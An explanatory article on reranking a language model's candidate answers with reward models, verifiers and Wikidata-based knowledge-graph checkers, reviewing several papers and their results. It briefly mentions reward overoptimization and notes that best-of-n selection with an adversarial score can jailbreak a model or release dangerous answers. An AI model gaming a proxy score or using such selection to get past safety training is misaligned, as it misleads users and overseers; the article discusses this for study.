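# Reranking a language model's candidate answers before release, with knowledge graphs and reward models

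## How a separate checker chooses among candidate answers

A language model writes an answer by drawing one fragment of text after another from a probability distribution, so the same prompt gives a different answer on almost every run. Because some answers are better than others, a developer can have the model write several, score each with a separate program, and show the user only the one with the highest score. This leaves the model unchanged, so it suits companies that rent a model through a restricted interface and cannot retrain it. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car manufacturer that wants to improve a third-party in-car assistant with feedback from its own users.

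Reranking matters to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, because it can change what users see without any retraining. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes it as moving alignment from training time to the moment of use. The base model is the language model that writes the answers, a candidate is any one of its answers to a given prompt, and the checker is whatever scores or accepts candidates.

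### The procedure

The standard version is best-of-n sampling, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, call simple, popular and well-performing. It runs like this:

1. The base model receives the prompt and writes n candidates, each drawn independently of the others.
2. The checker takes the prompt together with each candidate and returns a number.
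3. The system releases the candidate with the highest number and discards the rest.

With one candidate answer (n = 1), the system is the same as the base model. With n = 16, it writes and scores sixteen answers for each one the user reads. Somebody also has to build the checker, and Emadi (2026) points out in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* that published comparisons may leave out this work.

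Best-of-n is a form of reranking that orders the candidates by score and releases the top one, even if all n are bad. The user then gets whichever bad answer scored highest, with no sign that anything went wrong. Filtering instead discards every candidate that scores below a threshold. If several candidates remain, a further rule must pick one. If none remain, the system can decline to answer or keep trying. Beirami and colleagues analyse a procedure called rewind-and-repeat, which draws one answer at a time until one reaches the threshold. If one answer in twenty passes, this takes twenty draws on average. If nothing the base model writes would pass, the loop never ends, so a working system needs a limit on the number of draws and a fallback for when it reaches that limit.

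Checkers also differ in whether they score each candidate separately or compare candidates with one another. A separate score does not depend on the other candidates, so n candidates need only n evaluations, and the developer can compare each score with a threshold. Comparing candidates in pairs takes up to n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for four candidates and 2,016 for sixty-four. A language model can also rank the whole list in one prompt. *Reranking Answers of Large Language Models with Knowledge Graphs* (Salnikov, Le and colleagues, 2026) mentions a "setwise" variant from document search, which considers a set of items jointly and reportedly beat all of these methods on both efficiency and effectiveness. However, a ranking shows only which candidate is best in the pool, not whether it is good enough to release, so the developer cannot use the ranking alone to decide when to withhold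 an answer.

Majority voting needs no checker. The system releases the most common candidate answer, on the theory that correct lines of reasoning lead to the same answer while mistakes lead to different ones. This works for a name or a number but makes little sense for an essay.

### What can serve as a checker

For open-ended text the usual checker is a reward model, a model that developers train, usually on human comparisons, to give an answer a numerical score. Liu and colleagues describe the common construction: take a pretrained language model, remove its final output layer, and attach a new one that returns a single number r. Human annotators look at two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Training then adjusts the scores so that they fit those choices under the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons:

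P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When a reward model gives two answers equal scores, it predicts that each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 2 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 88%. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt would not change how well the model fits its training data. This doesn't affect reranking, because the candidates all answer the same prompt. It makes filtering harder, because training doesn't ensure that a score of 2.3 indicates the same quality from one prompt to the next. A developer who wants to set a threshold has to determine separately what quality a given score indicates.

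Instead of training a reward model, a developer can prompt an ordinary language model to act as judge. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) treats reward models and judges as scoring functions, where reward models return any value between 0 and 1 and judges return either 0 or 1. The judges' scores produce ties, which the system has to break some other way.

For mathematics and code, the checker can be a program that compares a final answer with a reference or runs a candidate against a set of tests. Such checks are much less noisy than human preferences, though Liu and colleagues note that they usually measure quality narrowly, leaving out helpfulness, safety and tone. Tests also let some wrong programs through, and the share of bad candidates that a checker passes is called its false acceptance rate. Reference answers exist only in benchmarks, so a checker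 can't use one when someone asks a new question.

A classifier estimates the probability that a text belongs to some category, such as texts that contain dangerous instructions. Developers mostly use classifiers as filters.

The remaining kind of checker looks facts up. A knowledge graph is a database of facts that it stores as triples of subject, relation and object. Wikidata, the collaborative database that supports Wikipedia, is one of the most widely used. Salnikov and colleagues work with the question of which actor starred in *Titanic* and was born in Los Angeles. Two triples bear on the candidate "Leonardo DiCaprio":

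- (*Titanic*, cast member, Leonardo DiCaprio)
- (Leonardo DiCaprio, place of birth, Los Angeles)

A checker that finds the facts behind a candidate answer in the knowledge graph, where they are stored as triples, has grounds for giving that answer a high score. It must first match the names in the question and the candidate to the right entries, a step called entity linking. Shared names can make this difficult, as with *Titanic*, which is both a film and a ship. A missing triple is also hard to interpret, because the fact may be false or nobody may have entered it yet.

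The word "ranking" also covers other uses of the same tools. *KG-Rank* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) ranks and reranks triples from a medical knowledge graph before the model writes, then gives the model the most relevant ones, so it ranks the model's input rather than its answers. A model can also be trained on its own selected answers, as Beirami and colleagues report for Meta's Llama 2. This training changes the model's parameters, whereas selection before release leaves them unchanged and must be repeated for every prompt.

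### Proxy score and true quality

The checker gives each answer a proxy score, which stands in for its true quality, or how well it matches what users want. For example, a reward model might score four candidate answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" after training on data that happened to favour full, confident sentences. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

| Candidate | Text | Proxy score | True quality (0–10) |
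|---|---|---|---|
| A | Canberra. | 0.8 | 7 |
| B | Sydney, the country's largest city and the seat of its federal parliament. | 2.3 | 1 |
| C | Canberra, a city that planners laid out as the seat of government. | 1.9 | 9 |
| D | Vienna. | −1.5 | 0 |

Best-of-4 releases B, but picking a candidate at random would have served the user better on average, since the mean true quality of the four is 4.25. The reward model is still not bad by the usual measure, because it orders four of the six pairs of candidates correctly. It scores B only 0.4 above C, which corresponds to a preference of about 60%, but best-of-4 always releases the top-scoring candidate, however small its lead.

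Filtering by score would not have helped. A threshold of 1 passes B and C, 2 passes only B, and 2.5 passes nothing. A knowledge-graph lookup for the triple (Australia, capital, Canberra) would have rejected B and D but could not have distinguished A from C.

Liu and colleagues describe the general problem by treating true quality as the proxy score plus an error. A reward model with a small average error can still mislead, because selection takes the candidate with the highest score, and a candidate often scores highest because the error in its favour is large. More candidates mean more chances of such an error, and past some point true quality can fall while the score still rises, which researchers call reward overoptimization.

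### The pool and the checker's skill

In the Canberra example, two of the base model's four candidates were right, so the error came from the checker. Measuring the base model and the checker separately requires the pool hit rate (also called coverage, pass@n or Hit@N), which is the share of prompts for which at least one of the n candidates is right. No reranker's accuracy can exceed this rate, because a checker cannot release an answer that the base model did not write. Emadi warns against reading the rate as performance. A study that generates 100 answers per question and counts a question as solved if any of them is correct has measured the pool, but users of a deployed system receive only one answer.

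*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) varies the checker while keeping the candidate answers fixed, which makes the checker's effect unusually easy to isolate. A base model with one billion parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 512 grade-school mathematics problems. Hou then applied checkers of known quality to the same 16,384 answers.

| How the system picks one of 32 | Share of released answers that are right |
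|---|---|
| No selection | 20.9% |
| Perfect checker | 77.2% |
| Checker with 10% of its verdicts flipped | 53.1% |
| Majority vote, no checker | 45.5% |
| Checker with 30% of its verdicts flipped | 28.7% |
| Checker that tests only the answer's format | 21.3% |

The perfect checker reaches the pool hit rate exactly. A checker that is right nine times in ten keeps only 57% of the possible gain because it also passes some wrong answers. If just one of the 32 candidates is right, for example, the checker probably passes it along with about three of the 31 wrong ones, all with the same score. If the system then picks at random among those that passed, it picks the right one a little more than a quarter of the time. When the checker is wrong 30% of the time, counting votes works better than using it. The format check gains almost nothing. Under the same prompt, about 94% of the base model's answers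 to Hou's test questions already had the required format, so the check hardly distinguishes one candidate from another.

Hou's flips are random, unlike a real checker's errors. A reward model that favours confident sentences will favour them every time, so the table may overstate how well a real checker with the same error rate would perform.

Sampling more candidates can widen the gap between how often the pool contains a right answer and how often the selected answer is right. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports that, on a hard set of formal geometry problems, 16 candidates included a right answer 68.93% of the time, but the selected answer was right only 37.99% of the time. That gap was 31 percentage points, up from 22 with 8 candidates.

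*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) offers a rule of thumb from a simulation. If a checker's scores correlate with true quality at a level ρ, best-of-n achieves a fraction ρ of the improvement a perfect checker would bring. At ρ = 0.5 and n = 4,096, the simulated fraction was 50.2%. The rule assumes that the correlation holds up to the highest scores. Under that assumption, extra candidates never do harm, so the simulation cannot show reward overoptimization. The rule is therefore probably optimistic for a learned reward model.

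### How far selection can move the answers

Selection changes which answers users see, and the usual measure of how much is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For each released answer, take the logarithm of its probability under selection divided by its probability under the base model, then average over the released answers. The result is zero if selection changes nothing. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-n a simple formula bounds it:

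KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

That gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.17 for n = 64. Going from 16 candidates to 64 takes four times as much compute and adds only about 1.3 nats.

The formula follows from assigning each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, where u = 0.9 means the answer outscores 90% of what the base model writes. A single draw is equally likely to have any rank, so the highest of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). The average logarithm of that density is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. For the highest of n draws, the average of log u is −1/n, so the result is log n − (n − 1)/n.

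The divergence formula treats every rank as a different answer. When the base model is likely to write the same answer more than once, many ranks hold the same answer and the true divergence is smaller than the formula gives. Several earlier papers had used the formula as an equality, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound in general. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one of which scores higher. Selection can at most release the better answer every time, which is a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) states that the formula is exact when there are infinitely many possible answers, each has a different score, and the distribution of scores is continuous and strictly increasing.

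No real system meets those conditions exactly, but long answers come close. If no single answer has a probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues show that the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 16 and δ of one in a million, that is less than 0.0005 nats. But in their tests with Google's Gemma 9B model, the formula was loose for prompts with short factual answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", where the model gives much the same reply each time.

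A cruder limit holds for any way of choosing, including votes and whole-list comparisons. An answer can reach the user only if one of the n draws produces it, so selection can make an answer at most n times as likely as it was in a single draw. Schweisthal and colleagues derive an expression for this ratio under best-of-n, and it has the same upper limit. The limit applies to right answers as well as wrong ones. If the base model produces the right answer once in 10,000 tries, best-of-64 will release it at most 64 times in 10,000, even with a perfect checker.

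Beirami and colleagues value a small divergence because it implies that the base model's capabilities largely survive. But a small divergence doesn't show that selection has improved the answers, because the formula depends on n and not on the checker's scores. Suppose that one base-model answer in 1,000 contains dangerous instructions, and the checker picks the best of 64 answers. The divergence stays within the same 3.17 nats however the checker ranks them, but a checker that ranks the dangerous answers last almost never releases one, while a checker that ranks them first, through a fault or by design, releases one on about 6% of prompts.

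Win rates also need careful interpretation. Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-n beats a single base-model answer at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 80% for n = 4 and 98% for n = 64. If the same checker selects the answer and judges the comparison, and ties are rare, any checker comes close to that limit, even one that scores answers arbitrarily. Beirami and colleagues also note that best-of-n with an adversarial score is an effective way to jailbreak a model, or get past its safety training.

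## Short factual answers reranked by their connections in Wikidata

The answer to many factual questions is a single name, and Wikidata often has entries for both that name and the names in the question. This makes such questions a natural test of a knowledge graph as a checker. Salnikov and colleagues built a checker that scores each candidate partly by its connections to the names in the question, and tested it with four base models. *Large Language Models Meet Knowledge Graphs to Answer Factoid Questions* (Salnikov, Le and colleagues, 2023) described an earlier version that covered two of the four models.

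Both papers start from the hypothesis that a right answer has informative, and usually simpler, connections to the entities in the question. In their results, reranking can greatly improve a weak base model's answers, but most of that improvement doesn't require the graph, so the results support a weaker claim than the 2026 paper makes.

### From a question to a ranked list

The base models are two sizes of Google's T5 from 2020 (T5-Large-SSM and T5-XL-SSM), Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. Salnikov and colleagues first trained each one on questions from Mintaka, a set of 20,000 question-and-answer pairs annotated with links from names to Wikidata entries.

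Salnikov and colleagues generated candidates with diverse beam search. Ordinary beam search extends several partial answers in parallel, keeps the most probable ones at each step, and tends to end with minor variations on one answer. Diverse beam search splits the parallel answers into groups and penalises a group for repeating text from earlier groups. Their search used 200 parallel answers in 20 groups. These candidates are not independent draws, so the best-of-n formulas in the previous section don't apply, but the pool hit rate still limits accuracy.

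The next step is entity linking. For Mintaka, the question's entities come from the dataset's own annotations, which removes one source of error that a deployed system would face. The program then finds the shortest paths through Wikidata from each question entity to the candidate. The entries on those paths, together with all the links Wikidata records among them, form the candidate's subgraph.

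In the earlier example of the *Titanic* star born in Los Angeles, the question entities are the film and the city. Leonardo DiCaprio's subgraph has three entries and two links, and both question entities are one step away from him.

The subgraph then supplies two kinds of input to a ranker. One is a set of numbers that describe its shape:

- the number of entries, links, cycles and bridges (a bridge is a link whose removal would split the subgraph)
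- the average length of the shortest paths from the question entities to the candidate, which is 1 for DiCaprio
- the density, m/(n(n − 1)) for n entries and m links, which is 2/6 or about 0.33 for DiCaprio
- two measures of how central an entry is, Katz centrality and PageRank. PageRank, which Google developed for web pages, is high for an entry when many others link to it, especially if those score high themselves.

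The other kind of input is text. The simplest method lists the links one after another, as in "Leonardo DiCaprio, place of birth, Los Angeles, Titanic, cast member, Leonardo DiCaprio". Salnikov and colleagues also tried two neural models that turn the links into fluent sentences, but both made mistakes. For the same subgraph, one wrote that DiCaprio played Jack Sparrow, a character from a different film series, and the other put him in the crew of the *Titanic*. The candidate's name was right in about 83% of the first model's texts and 77% of the second's. With T5-Large's candidates, the plain list of links gave slightly better rankings than either model's text.

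A wrong candidate's subgraph can also contain the right answer. DiCaprio's father, for example, might connect to *Titanic* only through his son. In 2023 Salnikov and colleagues found that 12.8% of the subgraphs in their test data contained the right answer but had a different candidate. They therefore added markers around the candidate's name in the graph text, a step they call highlighting.

Finally, a ranker turns these inputs into a score. Salnikov and colleagues trained several rankers on answers labeled 1 if right and 0 if wrong. They used linear and logistic regression, a decision-tree method called CatBoost, and MPNet, a small language model with an added layer that outputs a score. MPNet performed best of these on Mintaka. It takes only text, so it doesn't directly use PageRank or path length.

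### Most of the gain comes without the graph

The main measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of questions for which the released answer is right. Salnikov and colleagues left out Mintaka's yes/no and counting questions because answers like "yes" and "4" have no useful Wikidata entry to connect to. The graph text in this table is the plain list of links. Qwen2.5, a general-purpose language model, ranks the candidates from a prompt, with no training on the task.

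| How the system picks an answer | T5-Large | Mistral | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's first answer | 23.95% | 46.55% | 51.73% |
| Majority vote | 22.13% | 42.28% | 48.58% |
| MPNet, text only | 36.63% | 50.87% | 51.62% |
| MPNet, with graph text | 38.97% | 49.56% | 50.74% |
| MPNet, with graph text and highlighting | 38.67% | 51.46% | 52.68% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no graph | 41.41% | 50.97% | 52.17% |
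| Qwen2.5 7B, with graph text | 39.33% | 50.42% | 51.62% |

Reranking T5-Large's candidates with MPNet raised accuracy by 15.0 points. The question and the candidate alone accounted for 12.7 of those points, and the graph text added the other 2.3. A text-only ranker can't look up facts, but it can learn that a question asking for an actor needs a person as its answer, and it may have picked up some facts in its own training.

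Qwen2.5 did even better on this pool without the graph, and adding the graph text lowered its accuracy by 2.1 points. Graph text lowered accuracy for both rankers, Qwen2.5 and Mistral 7B, on all four Mintaka pools. These results fit poorly with the paper's conclusion that subgraph information can significantly improve answer selection. The information may be useful, but only to a ranker that has learned to use it.

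For the Mistral pool, plain graph text made MPNet worse than text alone, and highlighting turned that loss into a 0.6-point gain. The evidence for using the graph is slightly stronger in the Mixtral pool. Text-only MPNet gained nothing there, while highlighted graph text raised accuracy to 52.68%, the best result for that pool but only one point above Mixtral's first answer.

There is better evidence that the subgraphs contain a real signal. CatBoost, using only numbers that describe a subgraph's shape, picked the right answer from T5-Large's candidates 26.1% of the time, compared with 2.8% for a random ordering and 23.95% for T5-Large's own first answer. Adding the same numbers to a text-only CatBoost ranker raised its accuracy from 24.2% to 31.3%. But MPNet was more accurate than that with text alone, so much of the information in the shape seems to overlap with what a better text ranker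 can already extract from text.

The graph played a larger role in the 2023 paper, where Salnikov and colleagues reranked T5-XL's candidates and raised accuracy from 32% to 38%. A ranker given only the question and the candidate reached 33%, so the highlighted graph text seemed to account for five of the six points. In the 2026 paper, text-only MPNet reached 37.05% on a T5-XL pool, and highlighted graph text raised that to 39.50%. The two papers measure accuracy on different sets of questions, so the levels aren't comparable, but the graph's contribution fell from about five points to two and a half, possibly because the later text-only ranker is a fairer baseline.

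Single comparisons in these tables also call for some caution. Salnikov and colleagues ran the trained MPNet rankers three times and report the spread. For one version with neural graph text and highlighting, the runs averaged 26.07%, with a standard deviation of 18.44 points. Two runs near 39% and one at zero would give those figures, so one run probably failed completely.

Majority voting did worse than the base model's first answer in all three columns. This is probably because diverse beam search discourages repetition, so an answer's frequency is a weaker indicator of the probability the model assigns to it.

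### Why stronger base models gain less

The gain from the best MPNet ranker falls from 15.0 points for T5-Large to 4.9 for Mistral and 1.0 for Mixtral, partly because there is less room to improve. After reranking, the right answer was among the top three about 63% of the time for each model, so each model's candidate pool must contain the right answer at least that often. T5-Large's first answer was right only 24% of the time, which left at least 39 points to gain. Mixtral's first answer was right only about 11 points less often than that 63%. Mixtral's advantage over T5-Large was mostly in putting the right answer first, which is also what the ranker is meant to do.

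MPNet also achieved a smaller share of the possible improvement with Mixtral, about 8%, compared with 38% for T5-Large. A ranker can replace right answers as well as wrong ones, and a better base model has more right answers to lose. Suppose, for illustration, that a ranker moves the right answer to first place in 45% of the questions where it is in the pool but not first, and displaces it in 10% of those where it was already first. T5-Large would then gain 17.6 points and lose 2.4, while Mixtral would gain 5.1 and lose 5.2, a net loss of 0.1.

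Such losses are more likely because the trained rankers' inputs don't include the base model's ordering or probabilities. The rankers therefore lack evidence that becomes more useful as the base model improves. CatBoost reached at most about 45% on Mixtral's candidates, while keeping the original order would have given 51.73%. Salnikov and colleagues acknowledge that simple rankers can replace good first answers, and recommend their method mainly where the base model's first answer is unreliable.

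This matters for using the method today because the base models are old. The paper uses OpenAI models from 2025 only to find names in questions. Reranking would probably help a current model less on well-known facts than it helped these older ones. It might still help on obscure facts, but the Mintaka averages don't separate obscure entities from famous ones.

### When nobody has marked the names

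Reviewers of the first version that Salnikov and colleagues submitted to *Semantic Web*, which publishes its reviews, raised several of these problems. Two of the three asked for major revisions in 2025. One reviewer objected that the only rival method was a simple ranker that compares the meaning of texts. Another noted that the paper lacked significance tests and that many real systems can't rely on perfect entity linking. The third observed that text seemed to matter more than graph structure, and asked for a second dataset and for cases where the text misleads but the graph helps.

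The revised paper has stronger baselines, including Qwen2.5, and a second dataset, but it does not report the requested test on misleading text. In April and June 2026, two reviewers recommended accepting the version that Salnikov and colleagues resubmitted. In their published comments, which are a few sentences each, the reviewers don't discuss whether the new results support the paper's claim about the graph.

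The second dataset, MKQA, consists of questions people asked Google. It links the answers to Wikidata but not the names in the questions, so Salnikov and colleagues had to link those themselves. They prompted a language model to list each name with the title of the matching entry, then searched Wikidata for that title and took the first result. Their prompt includes the example "Hamilton wins race in Monaco?", where the model should identify Hamilton as the racing driver Lewis Hamilton and not, say, a city in Canada. If the model gets this wrong, every path in the subgraph starts from the wrong entity, and the ranker receives true facts about something the user didn't ask about.

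| How the system picks an answer on MKQA | T5-Large | T5-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's first answer | 9.25% | 43.06% |
| Majority vote | 9.61% | 43.06% |
| Linear regression, text only | 4.27% | 22.78% |
| Linear regression, text and graph numbers | 6.76% | 40.21% |
| MPNet, text only | 7.47% | 25.39% |
| MPNet, with graph text | 8.90% | 36.42% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no graph | 8.19% | 25.62% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with graph text | 6.52% | 27.64% |

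None of the rankers improved on T5-XL's own first answer. For T5-Large, the best trained ranker, a logistic regression on numeric text and graph features, tied with majority voting at 9.61%. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 281 questions, in which case both methods got one more question right than T5-Large's own first answers did.

The graph seems to help more here than on Mintaka. It added 11 points to MPNet and 17 to linear regression with T5-XL's candidates. But the text-only versions of these rankers had lost almost half of the base model's right answers, and the graph recovered only some of that loss. Even with the graph, reranking was less accurate than using the base model alone.

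The MKQA results don't support Salnikov and colleagues' claim, based on both datasets, that the method is robust across base models and entity-linking quality. They also can't show how much of the failure comes from entity linking, because the questions changed along with the linking method. Testing the method on Mintaka with both the dataset's annotations and automatic links would separate the two causes.

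### The same subgraphs in a shared task

In 2024 the TextGraphs-17 workshop ran a competition on this problem. The organisers, who included Salnikov, gave every team the same questions, candidates and shortest-path subgraphs, so differences in candidate generation or path extraction couldn't affect the comparison. The test set had 1,000 questions and 10,961 question-candidate pairs. The main measure was F1, which combines the share of accepted candidates that are correct with the share of correct candidates that a system accepts.

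*JellyBell at TextGraphs-17 Shared Task* (Belikova, Beliakin and Konovalov, 2024) shows how the graph affected a language model's choices. It tested two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 by asking them to pick an answer and varying what else the prompt contained.

| Extra information in the prompt | Llama 3 8B, F1 | Llama 3 70B, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.22 | 74.10 |
| Wikidata descriptions of the candidates | 50.84 | 76.47 |
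| Descriptions and graph text | 42.04 | 74.89 |
| Descriptions and web-search results | 59.60 | 80.99 |
| Descriptions, web results and graph text | 42.03 | 78.45 |

The short descriptions helped, partly because they distinguish candidates with the same name, such as the multiple Bob Dylans in Wikidata. Web results helped much more. Graph text lowered the score in all four comparisons, and for the smaller model it removed all the benefit of the web search. This agrees with the results for Qwen2.5 and Mistral as rankers on Mintaka. However, Llama 3 70B had written the graph text from the raw links, so some of the harm may come from the rewriting.

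The graph helped somewhat when the researchers ran three copies of the larger model, each with a different source, and released the answer from whichever copy had the widest gap between its first and second choices. This method scored 83.35, and about a tenth of its answers came from the copy with the graph. The best system in the competition's private test scored 85.90.

Tang, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *HW-TSC at TextGraphs-17 Shared Task*, scored 83.21 by giving Anthropic's Claude 3 the graph paths, asking it for a confidence grade and telling it the task was very important. They don't report a run of the model without the paths, so it is unclear how much the graph contributed to the score.

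### Cost and coverage

Wikidata's public query service cuts off long searches, so Salnikov and colleagues loaded the whole graph onto their own machine. Each process that extracts subgraphs needs about 80 GB of memory, and they used 1 TB to run several at once. The work also grows with the number of candidates, since each one needs its own set of paths. Ranking with a 7B model needs no copy of Wikidata and did about as well on Mintaka.

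The method covers only questions whose answer is an entity, and all the experiments are in English. In 2023 Salnikov and colleagues trained a classifier to identify yes/no and counting questions, which it did with 98% balanced accuracy. The system released the base model's first answer to those questions without checking it.

### A short path can support the wrong answer

A connection between two entries shows that Wikidata records some relation between them, but the question is about a particular relation. Gloria Stuart, who played the elderly Rose in *Titanic*, was born in Santa Monica and died in Los Angeles. If Wikidata records her place of death, her subgraph has the same shape as DiCaprio's, with one link to the film and one to the city, so every number that describes the shape is the same for both. Only the label on one link differs, "place of death" instead of "place of birth", and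 a ranker has to use the text to distinguish them.

Tang and colleagues give an example from the competition data that shows the same problem. The question is who was formerly an actor and is now a Republican senator. Arnold Schwarzenegger looks like an excellent candidate because he has direct links to "actor" and to the Republican Party, but he was a governor and never a senator. John McCain, who was a senator, has a longer path to "actor", through his recorded occupation of television presenter. Bob Dole's subgraph links "actor" to a Russian encyclopedia that also describes the United States.

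Popular entries link to so many others that they create short paths with little meaning. Salnikov and colleagues found that the shortest path from the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin to China ran through Japan. In the 2023 data, the subgraphs of right answers were only slightly simpler on average than those of wrong answers, with 2.98 entries and 3.31 links compared with 3.14 entries and 3.64 links. A difference that small can shift a ranking but can't be used to determine whether a particular candidate is right.

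Reranking by closeness helps most when the question lists connections the answer must have, as the *Titanic* question does. In Mintaka, these are called intersection questions. In 2023 the reranker of Salnikov and colleagues raised accuracy on them from 36% to 53%. On simple questions, such as where Michael Phelps was born, accuracy rose only from 34% to 35%.

Some of the larger gains came on questions that the paths alone can't answer. Accuracy on superlatives, such as the youngest tribute in *The Hunger Games*, rose from 28% to 41%. A path can show that a candidate is a character in the story, which rules out many wrong answers, but it doesn't compare ages. Accuracy on questions with a "not" in them rose from 14% to 36%. The right answer to "Which Mario Kart game did Yoshi not appear in?" is the game without a link to Yoshi, so a ranker has to take the question into account and not just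 prefer close candidates. It can learn to favor candidates without a link, but it will then make mistakes when a Wikidata editor has forgotten to add one.

Sometimes the relevant fact isn't in the subgraph. Tang and colleagues asked Claude 3 which of the *Lunar Chronicles* books did not come out in 2015. The paths connected the books to the series, but none included a publication year, so the model answered from memory and the subgraph provided no evidence for the released answer.

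Checking the relation would require translating the question into a formal query, such as a search for people with both a cast-member link from *Titanic* and a place-of-birth link to Los Angeles. This method, called semantic parsing, can fail if the program translates the question incorrectly or if Wikidata lacks one of the facts. But an empty result gives the system a reason to withhold its answer, which reranking alone doesn't provide.

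## Conversational replies checked against a knowledge graph

A conversational reply is harder to check against a knowledge graph than an answer that is just a name. It can contain several claims, only some of which the graph covers, along with questions, opinions and small talk that no database could confirm. The checker has to combine the results for each claim into one score, and how it combines them can change which reply the user sees.

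In *RHO (ρ)*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2022) built an early reranker for conversational replies. Their base model is BART-base, a small language model that predates ChatGPT by about three years. They trained it on OpenDialKG, a set of English conversations between two people, using only those that annotators had matched to a path through a knowledge graph. The base model and the checker are therefore both given the relevant triples, which a deployed system would have to find.

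### Scoring a reply by a walk through the graph

One of the paper's examples is a conversation about the film *X-Men 2*, which Bryan Singer directed. A reply that names Patrick Stewart as the director contradicts a triple, and Ji and colleagues call this error an intrinsic hallucination. If the reply adds "in 2004", neither the triples nor the conversation can confirm the date, and they call this an extrinsic hallucination.

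Their reranker is based on the assumption that a reader could infer the facts behind a faithful reply from the reply itself. In the example, those facts form a two-step walk from *X-Men 2* along the relation "directed by" to Bryan Singer, then backwards along the same relation to another of his films, *Superman Returns*. A small neural network takes the conversation and one candidate reply as input and estimates the probability of each step given the steps before it. The reply's score is the product of those probabilities.

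In an invented example, the two steps have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 for a reply that mentions both Singer and *Superman Returns*, so its score is their product, 0.30. For a reply that mentions Singer but no other film, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.1, and the score is 0.06. The system would therefore release the first reply. In the experiments, beam search supplied four candidates for each turn.

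This score depends on the whole text of the reply, whereas the path features that Salnikov and colleagues use describe how a short answer connects to the names in a question. But the score measures only how well the reply points to the expected triples. A reply could mention Singer and *Superman Returns*, score well, and still give the wrong year for both films, because no step of the walk involves a year.

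In the paper's example of successful reranking, the user asks about Natalie Portman, and the triples record that she starred in *No Strings Attached* and that the film is a romantic comedy. The system mentions only her role without reranking, but adds the genre when reranking is used. Both replies are faithful, and the reranker chose the one that used more of the triples.

When the network that scores the walks had to find the right path itself, it ranked that path first in only 20.49% of cases and among the top five in 44.77%. These figures don't give the reranker's error rate, because choosing among four replies is a different and probably easier task, but they suggest that its scores are noisy.

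### Most of the improvement came before reranking

Ji and colleagues also changed how the base model generates replies. They put the triples into its input as text and added numerical representations of the graph's entries and relations to the model's representations of the matching words. This step, called grounding, affects every candidate before reranking.

| System | Replies judged faithful | FeQA | BLEU-4 |
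|---|---|---|---|
| BART with Neural Path Hunter | 75.00% | 42.41 | 15.53 |
| RHO without reranking | 80.67% | 45.96 | 20.63 |
| RHO with reranking | 81.67% | 47.99 | 19.11 |

Neural Path Hunter is an earlier method that corrects names in a finished reply using names from the graph. The full system scored 6.67 points higher than this baseline on human-rated faithfulness, but it was already 5.67 points higher without reranking. Three annotators judged each of 100 replies per system, so the one point added by reranking amounts to three judgments out of 300 and could easily be chance.

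FeQA gives somewhat better evidence for the reranker. It generates questions from the source material, answers them once from the source and once from the reply, and measures how well the answers agree. Reranking raised the FeQA score by 2.03 points. But the source material includes the same triples the reranker uses, so FeQA can't show whether the reply is right about anything else.

BLEU-4, which measures how many short word sequences a reply shares with the human-written one, fell by 1.52 points. Ji and colleagues attribute this to human replies that go beyond the triples. In a conversation about the actress Judy Davis, for example, the person mentioned *The Ref* and *My Brilliant Career*. She starred in both, but only *The Ref* was in the triples, so the paper's definition counts the mention of *My Brilliant Career* as a hallucination. A reply is "faithful" in this sense if the conversation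 and the supplied triples support it, whether or not it is true.

A reply can be counted as a hallucination even when it is true and matches the system's triple. RHO generated a reply that said the Minnesota Twins had drafted the baseball player Todd Walker, which matched its triple. The Twins did draft Walker, in 1994, but Ji and colleagues count the reply as an intrinsic hallucination caused by a wrong triple. They think the relation should have been "dragged", because the person in the conversation had said that Walker "drags" the team down.

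### Checking each claim separately

A walk score doesn't show which part of a reply is wrong. A statement-level check does, by breaking the reply into claims and looking up each one. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucinations via Autonomous Knowledge Graph-based Retrofitting*, give the example of a draft that says Frédéric Chopin's father was Nicolas Chopin, who was born on June 17, 1771. The check has four steps:

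1. A language model extracts the claims. Here there are two, one about who the father was and one about his date of birth.
2. Entity linking matches "Nicolas Chopin" to his entry in Wikidata.
3. The system retrieves the triples around that entry and keeps the relevant ones, including (Nicolas Chopin, date of birth, April 15, 1771).
4. A language model compares each claim with those triples. The claim is supported if a triple agrees with it, contradicted if a triple conflicts with it, and absent if no triple settles it. The date in the draft is contradicted.

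A different value in the knowledge graph contradicts a claim only if the relation allows a single value. A person has one date of birth, so a different date conflicts with the claim. A film can have many actors, so a triple that names one of them doesn't rule out another. A checker that ignores this difference will reject true claims about relations that allow several values.

Guan and colleagues use the check, which they call KGR, to rewrite an answer, whereas a reranker chooses an existing one. When asked to name the region whose capital is the city where Alex Shevelev died, ChatGPT wrote in its draft that he died in Moscow and gave the Central Federal District as the answer. Wikidata lists Rome as his place of death. After the first correction, the draft said that Rome was the capital of the Central Federal District. A second round changed the region to Lazio.

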